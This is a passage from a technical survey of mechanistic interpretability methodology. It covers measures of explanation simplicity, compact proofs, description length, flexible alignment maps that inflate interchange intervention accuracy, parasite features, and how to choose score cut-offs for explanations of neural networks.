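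One part of a combined algorithm can pass this test while another fails. The order in which GPT-2 reads is an independent reason to expect it to add X and Y first, but there is no such reason to expect it to do so only for one particular list of inputs. If someone found a short rule that reproduced most of the list and also predicted the right algorithm for new inputs, the combination would be a better explanation than any of its parts. Without such a rule, the combination is mainly a record of where each algorithm works.

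### Counting parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The same explanations can rank differently depending on the measure.

Parsimony is the easiest measure to apply because it only requires counting an algorithm's variables, but it treats a variable with two values the same as one with a thousand. The count also depends on what is treated as a single variable. Parsimony favours the trivial model, which needs only one variable, so it cannot solve the problem that made a second measure necessary, which is that accuracy alone does not rule that model out.

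Researchers who study circuits often count connections instead. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections. At the level of detail Khadka uses, the network has about 32,000 connections between components. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if its output probabilities match the network's, and 0 if they are no closer than those of an empty circuit. Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, so Khadka compares circuits at matched faithfulness and treats the smaller one as better.

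For a simple logical puzzle, the program first found a circuit with 1,175 connections and a faithfulness of 0.826. After a short period of further training, it found a smaller and more faithful one, with 290 connections and a faithfulness of 0.920. Khadka also replaced circuits with random ones of the same size, which were not faithful, so size alone did not explain the results.

When two circuits for the same behaviour are equally faithful, comparing their sizes is useful. But size measures how much of the network someone would have to explain, not how long the explanation would be. The program does not determine what any of the 290 connections computes, and two circuits of equal size could need explanations of very different lengths.

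### Measuring the length of a proof

Another approach is to turn the explanation into a proof about the network and measure how long the proof takes to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. On average, they are right 99.92% of the time.

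A proof here guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. The null proof guarantees at least 0% and takes no work. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives its exact accuracy. Proofs that use some understanding of the network fall between these two. One of them uses the fact that if this kind of network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four, so a checker can skip most of the inputs. Shorter proofs simplify the network further and use worst-case estimates for whatever the simplification leaves out.

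The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers someone would still need to describe a network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right about its structure.

| Proof | Operations needed to check it | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Using sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
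| Shorter, with more simplification | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Same, with a simplified account of attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

Proof length handles the trivial model better than a count of variables does, because someone who knows nothing about the steps inside the network can guarantee its full accuracy only with the longest proof. The table also shows that a long proof isn't necessarily a detailed explanation, since the brute-force proof is by far the longest and treats the network as a black box. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful simplification gave better guarantees.

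The main difficulty is noise, because when part of a network has no structure anyone understands, the proof has to assume that its small errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three sets of weights separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A correct explanation can therefore score badly only because nobody can prove that the parts it omits are harmless. The proofs are also slow to write. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have so far written them by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

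### Measuring description length

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, thinks that guarantees of this kind won't be workable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that a network has no structure except what someone has pointed out, then measuring how surprising its behaviour still is. An explanation is judged by adding the number of bits needed to specify it to the surprise that remains, also in bits, and a lower total is better.

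The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs, though it looks random. Its lower half computes the opposite of its upper half, and a final OR gate joins them, so the circuit always computes "A or not A". The table shows how the cost changes as someone gradually notices this structure.

| What someone has noticed | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
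|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the first row, each of the 256 outputs could be true or false, so each adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75) bits per output. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds almost as many bits as it removes, until someone also sees the pattern in the other gates. "It always outputs true" describes the outputs perfectly and very briefly, but it doesn't reduce the total because it only restates the fact that needs explaining.

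ARC also uses the total to decide when a long list is acceptable. If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, a table of those facts may be the explanation with the lowest total, in which case the complete explanation is also the minimal one.

Adding the two parts assumes that a bit of explanation is worth as much as a bit of error. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use a similar split in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, but they keep the explanation's complexity separate from the information it loses, meaning what someone would have to add to recover the network's behaviour. They argue that statisticians add the two because their data are noisy, whereas a network is known exactly. They would rather have the user set a required accuracy and then look for the least complex explanation that meets it, which leaves open what accuracy to require.

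They also need a rule against empty explanations, since someone could correctly describe every part of a network as "a mathematical function". They therefore require each part's description to be detailed enough to rebuild what that part does, within some margin of error. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities, because a description that is short for a mathematician may be long for someone else. (An alignment map adds complexity too, and a complicated enough map can raise the score by itself.)

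The choice of what to describe also matters. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into pieces and tries to minimise the description length of the pieces needed for each input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed this approach further and applied it to a language model with 67 million weights. They explain that such a measure can go wrong if someone invents a separate piece for every training input, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that input. Each input then has a perfectly accurate explanation with only one piece, but together the pieces form a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network.

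This is the patchwork problem with one patch per input. Bushnaq and colleagues address it by requiring that the output stay about the same when they remove any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces, in whole or in part. An invented piece would usually fail this test, because leaving it in disrupts the output on other inputs. Explanations that pass can be merged, since the pieces needed for one input don't interfere with those needed for another.

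Their own decomposition only partly meets this requirement. They searched for the most damaging combination of removals and measured how far it changed the model's output probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 40.2 after 320 steps. They do not think the requirement should be absolute, because random noise in inactive parts can always add up in some rare combination. An explanation that leaves those parts out is, in their words, "*mostly* mechanistically faithful", and they usually accept this because the explanation is much shorter. They also point out that a short description of the weights in use may not give a short description of the computation, and that there is no general way yet to measure how long a description of the computation is.

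### Explanations that cannot be ranked

With two measures, some explanations are worse than others, but many are not comparable. The table shows five invented explanations of the same network, with simplicity measured by the number of rules.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40 | Unbeaten |
| B | 95% | 12 | Unbeaten |
| C | 90% | 15 | B is more accurate and has fewer rules |
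| D | 80% | 4 | Unbeaten |
| E | 75% | 9 | D is more accurate and has fewer rules |

Nobody has a reason to choose C or E, at least on these two measures. A, B and D lie on a Pareto frontier, where improving on one measure requires doing worse on the other. Someone who wants a complete explanation can choose A, and someone who wants a minimal one can choose D, without either being wrong about the scores.

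To rank these three, people have to decide how much accuracy they would give up to save one rule. A is best if the amount is below about 0.18 percentage points, D is best if it is above about 1.9 points, and B is best in between. The trivial model beats all five because it has 100% accuracy and only one rule, so researchers have to exclude it first or add a measure on which it does badly, such as strength.

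Real cases can be just as hard to rank. For sentences that end in "he" or "she", Khadka's program found one circuit with 628 connections and a faithfulness of 0.997, and another with 390 connections and a faithfulness of 0.995. Most people would probably choose the smaller circuit, but they would be judging that removing 238 connections matters more than losing 0.002 of faithfulness.

Adding a third measure can make the ranking less clear. In the table of proofs, the one with a simplified account of attention takes longer to check than the proof above it and gives a weaker guarantee. But it leaves only half as many dimensions unexplained, so neither proof is better on all three measures.

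Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to avoid choosing a single point on the frontier. Their method currently treats most pieces of the network as either needed for an input or not. They propose predicting how detailed a description must be before it includes each piece. One decomposition could then provide a range of descriptions, from a short one with only the most important pieces to one that fully recovers the network's performance. Readers could start with the short version and add to it. Adding detail this way would not work for the algorithms that Pîslar and colleagues compared, because an algorithm that stores X + Y has no variable for X alone, so a reader who wanted more detail would have to replace the variable rather than add another.

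## Checking that a high score is not produced by the mapping

A complicated enough alignment map can carry out steps of the algorithm that the network never performs. IIA will then be high even though the explanation is false.

### How a map can do the computing

With any alignment map, as with a rotation, the experimenter swaps some of the new coordinates and then applies the inverse map to turn the result back into activations. IIA compares only the final outputs, so it does not limit what the map computes.

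Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that gives the same answers as their comparison circuit but computes them differently. Its variable D1 is 1 when the first two inputs are equal, just like B1 in the comparison circuit. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing depends on D1, so changing it has no effect, whereas changing B1 in the comparison circuit always changes the output.

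The comparison circuit still matches this circuit perfectly under a map that sets B1 equal to D1, and sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 if they differ. The inverse map sets D1 equal to B1, and sets D2 to 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and to 0 if they differ. Suppose the base is 0, 0, 1, 0, the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, and the experimenter moves B1:

1. On the base, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so the map gives a B1 of 1 and a B2 of 0.
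2. On the source, D1 is 0, so B1 is 0. The experimenter copies this 0 into the base run.
3. B1 and B2 are now both 0, so the inverse map sets D2 to 1.
4. The output copies D2 and changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts.

The map compares B1 with B2 in step 3. The circuit has no such step, yet IIA is 100% for both variables. No rotation or other linear map (one that only adds up weighted copies of the activations) could achieve this, because the same change in D1 would have to raise D2 on some inputs and lower it on others.

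### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the same thing is possible in almost any network. If a network meets five assumptions, every algorithm for its task has an alignment map that gives an IIA of 100%, even when interventions change several variables at once. The map must be reversible and work on one layer at a time, but it can be as complicated as necessary.

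| Assumption | What it requires | When it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Texts and digital images |
| No lost information | Two different inputs never give the same activations in any layer | Language models with random weights, almost certainly, if we ignore rounding |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output | Most language models in practice, although there are known exceptions in theory |
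| Enough room | The network has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer | Most reasonable algorithms, given the size of modern networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input | Networks that people would normally bother to explain |

The three-number adder that stores the first number in L1 and the sum of the other two in L3 shows how the proof works. An interchange intervention has already ruled out the explanation that this network adds the first two numbers first. Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers, and that L2 holds the second number but has no effect on the output. No two inputs then give the same activations, and we can build a map that makes the false explanation score 100%:

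1. Give every possible input its own code number. The map turns the network's activations into three coordinates, one for S1 (the sum of the first two numbers), one for w (the third number) and one spare. On ordinary inputs, all three contain the input's code.
2. To read S1 from its coordinate, look up the input with that code and add its first two numbers. Find w in the same way.
3. Move the S1 coordinate from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. The coordinates now contain a mixture of two codes. No ordinary input produces a mixture, so the inverse map can turn it into any unused activations without affecting the network's ordinary answers.
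4. Work out the algorithm's output for this mixture. S1 is 9 and w is 5, so the total is 14. Make the inverse map return activations that lead the network to output 14, such as an L1 of 3.5 and an L3 of 10.5. Infinitely many activations would work, so every mixture can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.
5. In a deeper network, repeat this for each layer. The spare coordinates preserve the information that later layers need.

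This map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap. The network only has to turn the activations it receives into a total. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call such a map an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires perfect information about the network's structure and the activations the interventions change. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

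### Flexible maps on trained and untrained networks

To find out what maps can learn in practice, Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared single neurons, rotations and non-linear maps. They built the non-linear maps from small invertible neural networks. They learned each map on one set of interventions and measured IIA on another.

The first experiment used the pairs task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. Researchers would normally take this as evidence of where the network stores the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where they were stored. The most flexible maps scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

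The algorithm that stores the first object until the last step scored about 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map apparently lacked the capacity it needed. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99% on those, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data.

They then used Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named in the sentence, and it outputs the other person's name.

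With non-linear maps, all four models scored 100% while their weights were still random, though only the two larger models later learned the task. The two smaller ones scored lower after training than before, which would make little sense if IIA measured how closely they followed the algorithm. The table shows the largest model's results over the course of training. This model began to do the task around step 3,000.

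| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, four layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Rises roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and is close to perfect at the end |

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The scores from rotations vary with what the model has learned, while those from the eight-layer map barely do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps here, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

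### Which maps to allow

Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow all maps, every algorithm fits the network. A similar dispute arose over probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the activations, and researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

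Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if the rules for matching states are loose enough, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. One response is to restrict the maps enough to block this conclusion. Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some map, because the map gives an experimenter real control over the network. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains it well.

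They find it hard to see what more anyone could ask of an explanation that covers one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network, at one time. But people who see a small sample of what a network does almost always want to predict its behaviour on other inputs or after further training. Often they can't specify everything the task includes.

Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces have the same relation. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. An explanation of a network should support the same kind of prediction. This requires a new input to set the right internal variable to the right value, which Geiger, Harding and Icard think is unlikely when the map relies on something foreign to how the network works. They cite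 research by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira.

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't propose a fixed rule about which maps to allow. Linear maps have some justification, because later parts of a network can easily use linearly available information. But small networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their size, and a linear map can't separate the two. They therefore expect the right restriction to differ between systems and between tasks.

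Tests on new inputs give this reply only partial support. The best evidence for it is a follow-up experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues on the name task. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no match in the network with random weights, even with complex maps. The fully trained network still scored 100% with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a rotation. The random network's perfect score in the main experiment had apparently depended on names that were also in the map's training data.

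In the pairs task, however, the random networks scored above 80% on objects that were not in the training data. The map had presumably learned a general way to compare two objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist, but this fits only the results for the algorithm that stores the first object.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair is equal and at least one of the outer pairs is too. Two algorithms solve this task:

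- **And-Or-And** checks whether the first and middle pairs are both equal, checks whether the middle and last pairs are both equal, and answers "true" if either check succeeds.
- **And-Or** checks whether the middle pair is equal, checks whether either outer pair is equal, and answers "true" if both checks succeed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained two networks, each to follow a different algorithm in its second layer, then scored both algorithms on both networks. A swap with no effect would score about 50%.

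| Algorithm the network learned | Its score with a linear map | Rival's score with a linear map | Rival's score with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | About 75% | Almost 100% |
| And-Or | 100% | About 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but the non-linear map could not distinguish it from its rival, even on new interventions. New inputs of the same kind are therefore not enough to rule out a false explanation. The inputs have to differ in a way that a map could not have learned to handle by itself, as the new names did.

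### Several perfect explanations of one network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation of a given kind. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which a network could do in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it could check for each of the two unequal combinations separately.

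Méloux and colleagues first chose two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their variables. Both algorithms had an IIA of 100%, and each matched the network in several different places. They then started from the network and looked for circuits that compute "exclusive or" on their own. Many circuits did so without error, and the researchers could interpret each circuit's neurons as several different sequences of logic gates.

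They looked for the variables in groups of neurons, without a learned non-linear map, so the flexibility of such maps can't explain these results. The small size of the task may partly explain them. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, which give 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable, and two algorithms can easily agree on so few tests. A larger task allows more tests but also has more candidate algorithms.

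*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, even a fixed network and a fixed algorithm can have more than one alignment map between them.

Many philosophers of science accept that explanations can differ because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the method of simplification the same, so their explanations compete. They discuss three responses: accepting any explanation that allows prediction and control, adopting stricter criteria that leave only one explanation, or requiring several complementary kinds of evidence. Someone who only wants to control the small network could use either algorithm, but the two perfect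 scores don't establish which steps the network follows.

### Swaps along misleading directions

Linear maps can also give a false explanation a high score. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024 as an "interpretability illusion". The example involves two directions in a network's activations. The value along the first differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The second direction is dormant, which means that the value along it is the same on all ordinary inputs, but changing that value would affect the output.

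Suppose each direction is a single activation. The inactive one is −1 on the base and 1 on the source, and the dormant one is 0 on both. Swapping either alone leaves the output unchanged. But a rotation can make the swapped direction the diagonal between them. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that part to the base gives (0, 1). This switches on the dormant activation and changes the output, so the network seems to use information that normally has no effect.

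Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap can involve an inactive direction and still be faithful. For example, a network might store one variable in two activations while the next layer uses only one of them. The table compares this case with the illusion.

| Case | Base | Source | Base after a swap along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| One variable in two activations | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

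In both cases, the swap changes one activation that affects the output and one that doesn't. But in the second row it produces (1, 1), which also occurs naturally on the source, while in the first row it produces (0, 1), which no ordinary input produces. Comparing patched activations with natural ones can therefore help tell the cases apart.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for three common methods, including Boundless DAS, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. With all three, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. This is hard to avoid because values that occur naturally on their own may not occur naturally together. For example, if the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining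 the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

Unnatural activations do not always make an explanation wrong. Grant and colleagues consider them harmless if later parts of the network respond exactly as they would to natural ones. They are harmful if they change behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, or if they activate a path that the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then match the prediction for the wrong reason. Whether they matter also depends on the claim, since a change that has no effect on a layer's overall result may still undermine a claim about individual weights within that layer.

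An unnatural combination of activations lowered the score in the "p and q" network but raises it in the illusion. Grant and colleagues tried to prevent such combinations by penalizing unnatural activations while learning the map. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. A modified penalty also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. The researchers present the method as a first step.

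Comparing activations may not catch the problem that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found. They asked whether a linear map could make it look as though a language model chooses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". A competent model of English doesn't do this, but it may well have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A map can join the two so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. The model uses the verb direction all the time, so the patched activations may look natural, even though they would normally come from other sentences.

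They prove that a linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. A rotation can also do it under stricter conditions. In experiments on the language model Pythia-1b, rotations had some effect. A slightly more flexible map, which adds a reversible linear change to two of the rotated coordinates, had a strong effect.

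The same map also produced a much better match for the carry variable in Llama-3.1, which rotations had largely failed to find. That could have been good news for the school method of addition, but three further results suggest another parasite feature:

- The two coordinates separated inputs with a carry from those without one along one diagonal, but controlled the answer along the other. When the researchers used the same kind of map to find a genuine feature, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the two directions could line up.
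- Removing the two directions reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.
- A map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do.

None of this proves that Llama-3.1 has no carry variable, since the model could store one non-linearly. Models can also compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the model never used those two directions. The term "parasite" has no fully formal definition, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues rely on an informal idea of when two directions are causally unrelated. Whether they are unrelated is easy to judge for gender and verbs, but harder for a carry and an increase of 10.

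### Five checks on a high score

Researchers can use the following checks, in order, before treating a high IIA as evidence about the network:

1. Choose the kind of map before looking at any scores, and give a reason for the choice that doesn't depend on them. An explanation fails this check if simpler maps score badly and the only reason for allowing a more flexible one is that it scores well.
2. Learn the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. The check fails if the copy scores about as well as the trained network, as the Pythia models did. A trained network that cannot do the task is another useful comparison.
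3. Test the map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to learn it, such as new names instead of just new sentences. Failure is a fall towards the score that a swap with no effect would get. The network may also process the new inputs differently, so researchers should check that it still answers them correctly without any intervention.
4. Score rival algorithms with the same kind of map, and include one that the network almost certainly doesn't follow. If the implausible algorithm scores well, the map is too flexible or has joined unrelated directions. If two plausible algorithms score equally well, either could still be right, but the score gives no reason to prefer one of them.
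5. Compare the patched activations with natural ones. A warning sign is that they lie much further from the natural activations than those lie from each other, especially if the score falls when a penalty keeps them close. Parasite features can pass this comparison, so researchers should also remove the directions that the map found. If the network does the task just as well without them, it probably doesn't rely on them.

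## Deciding what score is enough, and whether this reopens the dispute

An explanation can pass all five checks with a score of 81%, but someone still has to decide whether 81% is enough. The formal definition of approximate abstraction includes a cut-off but does not set its value. Beckers and colleagues accept a simple model if its worst error is at most α, but do not specify α. Pîslar and colleagues pointed out that a score of 70% could belong to an algorithm that is mostly right or to one that misleads.

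A cut-off score can't select an explanation by itself, because the trivial model and the network treated as a model of itself both score 100%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a highly complex abstraction would have little point, since the network is already a causal model. In practice, researchers therefore have to decide how high a score to require from a fairly simple algorithm with real steps.

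### Two explanations with the same score

Suppose an algorithm matches a network on nine inputs in ten. If interchange interventions fail whenever the base or source is an input where the two don't match, the interventions succeed 90% × 90% = 81% of the time.

A wrong explanation can get the same score. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to work out "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true half the time. They searched the network for a place that held the final answer, and one in layer 7 scored about 78% even though it only tracked r. The value of r equals the final answer whenever "p and q" is false, which is the case for three-quarters of inputs.

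We can calculate the score a place should get if it holds only r. After the swap, the network combines r from the source with "p and q" from the base, while the explanation predicts the source's answer.

| Value of "p and q" | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| False on both inputs | 9/16 | All |
| True on both inputs | 1/16 | All |
| Different on the two inputs | 6/16 | Half |

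The total is 13/16, or about 81%, which is close to the measured score. A cut-off of 80% would accept both this explanation and the one that fails on a tenth of inputs, and a cut-off of 85% would reject both. Neither cut-off separates an explanation that is right about most inputs from this one, in which something used to compute the answer is wrongly identified as the answer itself.

The pattern of failures distinguishes them. Li and colleagues sort inputs into groups in which at least 98% of pairs can be swapped successfully in both directions, then train a classifier to predict the group of a new input. In the logic task, swaps worked within each group and often failed between groups. The groups differed in whether "p and q" was true, so the algorithm needed a variable for it. Li and colleagues added one, repeated the procedure and recovered the rest of the algorithm. They could also rule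 out "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answer as the algorithm they recovered.

They found a different pattern in a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the statement's position in the list and looks up the answer there. This worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but much less well for the six in between. Over all positions, only 24% of pairs of inputs passed in both directions. Sorting new inputs by position alone gave a group in which 90% of swaps worked, and using features from inside the model raised this to 98%. The explanation was nearly right for part of the list, despite its low overall score.

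A high score within a group can also mean little. When Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1, the overall score was 14.3%, but the scores within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities were about 98%. Moving the language from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a swap that had no effect would score just as well.

### Measuring the distance from a baseline

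Researchers can allow for this by asking how far a score has risen from what a worthless explanation would get:

Adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

In the logic task that Pîslar and colleagues used, a swap with no effect scores about 75%, so a score of 80% is only 20% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. In their addition task, the baseline is 10%, so a score of 80% is 78% of the way.

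The adjustment can also change how large a difference looks. Alpaca scored 90% for the algorithm that checks the lower limit and 70% for the one that computes a midpoint. Random rotations scored about 50% and 60%, so using them as the baseline gives adjusted scores of 80% and 25%.

The main advantage of this method is that zero has a clear meaning, which makes tasks easier to compare. But people have to choose between several baselines, including a swap with no effect, a constant answer, a random rotation and a network with random weights. They also need a cut-off, because an adjusted score of 60% shows that an explanation is better than the baseline, but the explanation may still not be good enough to use.

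### Testing a score statistically

Scores usually come from a sample of interventions, so a score just above the cut-off may be due to chance. Asiaee uses a standard bound to account for this. If researchers choose the number of interventions, n, in advance, they can be 95% confident that the true score lies within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the measured one. With 1,000 interventions, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so if the measured score is 81%, the true score could be anywhere from about 77% to 85%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 interventions.

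This bound doesn't hold if researchers watch the results and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee therefore provides intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A version that also accounts for how much the results vary can need far fewer tests. For a simplified image network that scored 98.4%, it took 342 tests to establish that the true score was above 95%, compared with 9,849 for the simpler version. Asiaee tried targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, but the user still has to choose the target, and the method gives no reason to prefer one.

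Other tests compare a circuit with an ideal or with random circuits, which might seem to remove the need for a cut-off. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the network as the network is to outperform the circuit.
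- **Independence:** after someone removes the circuit, the performance of the rest of the network has no statistical connection with the original performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than connections on random paths that the researchers add for comparison.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that people programmed into networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
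| Continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a description of computer code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes a more lenient test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The two circuits that failed every strict test passed this one even when the random circuits had 90% as many connections as the whole network. The other two circuits from trained networks outperformed random circuits with 30% as many connections. A researcher could therefore use the same circuit as evidence for or against the idea that small circuits carry out a network's tasks, depending on the test.

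The circuit for names comes from Wang and colleagues, and every part of it passed their minimality test. That test keeps a part if it matters after some other parts are removed. Shi and colleagues instead remove one connection at a time from the intact circuit. They found that they could remove about 20% of the connections in the circuit for names, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness.

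The tests also contain several choices that resemble cut-offs. Shi and colleagues count a circuit as equivalent if it outperforms the network on 40% to 60% of inputs. This criterion ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that does slightly worse on every input fails, while one that does much better on half the inputs and much worse on the rest passes. Passing means only that the data did not contradict equivalence, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

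*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether a selected set of attention heads has an unusually large effect, and warns that a statistically significant result does not establish that the set is minimal or unique. Statistical tests are worth using with any cut-off because they guard against chance results, but the choice of cut-off needs a separate justification.

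### Counting the cost of mistakes

One possible reason is what happens when the explanation is wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He would have liked to know why the scientists behind the first atomic bomb test thought they were sure enough that it would not start a runaway chain reaction. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's 2009 version of the argument, which holds that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

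For a neural network, this can give an exact cut-off. Suppose an engineer wants to know how a network's answers will change after many different internal edits. For each edit, the engineer can trust the algorithm's prediction, which costs nothing, or check it by running the edited network, which costs 1 unit. A wrong prediction costs k units. If the algorithm is right with probability a, trusting it costs k × (1 − a) on average. This is less than the cost of a check when:

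a > 1 − 1/k

| Cost of a wrong prediction, compared with a check | Trusting the algorithm pays above |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 80% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

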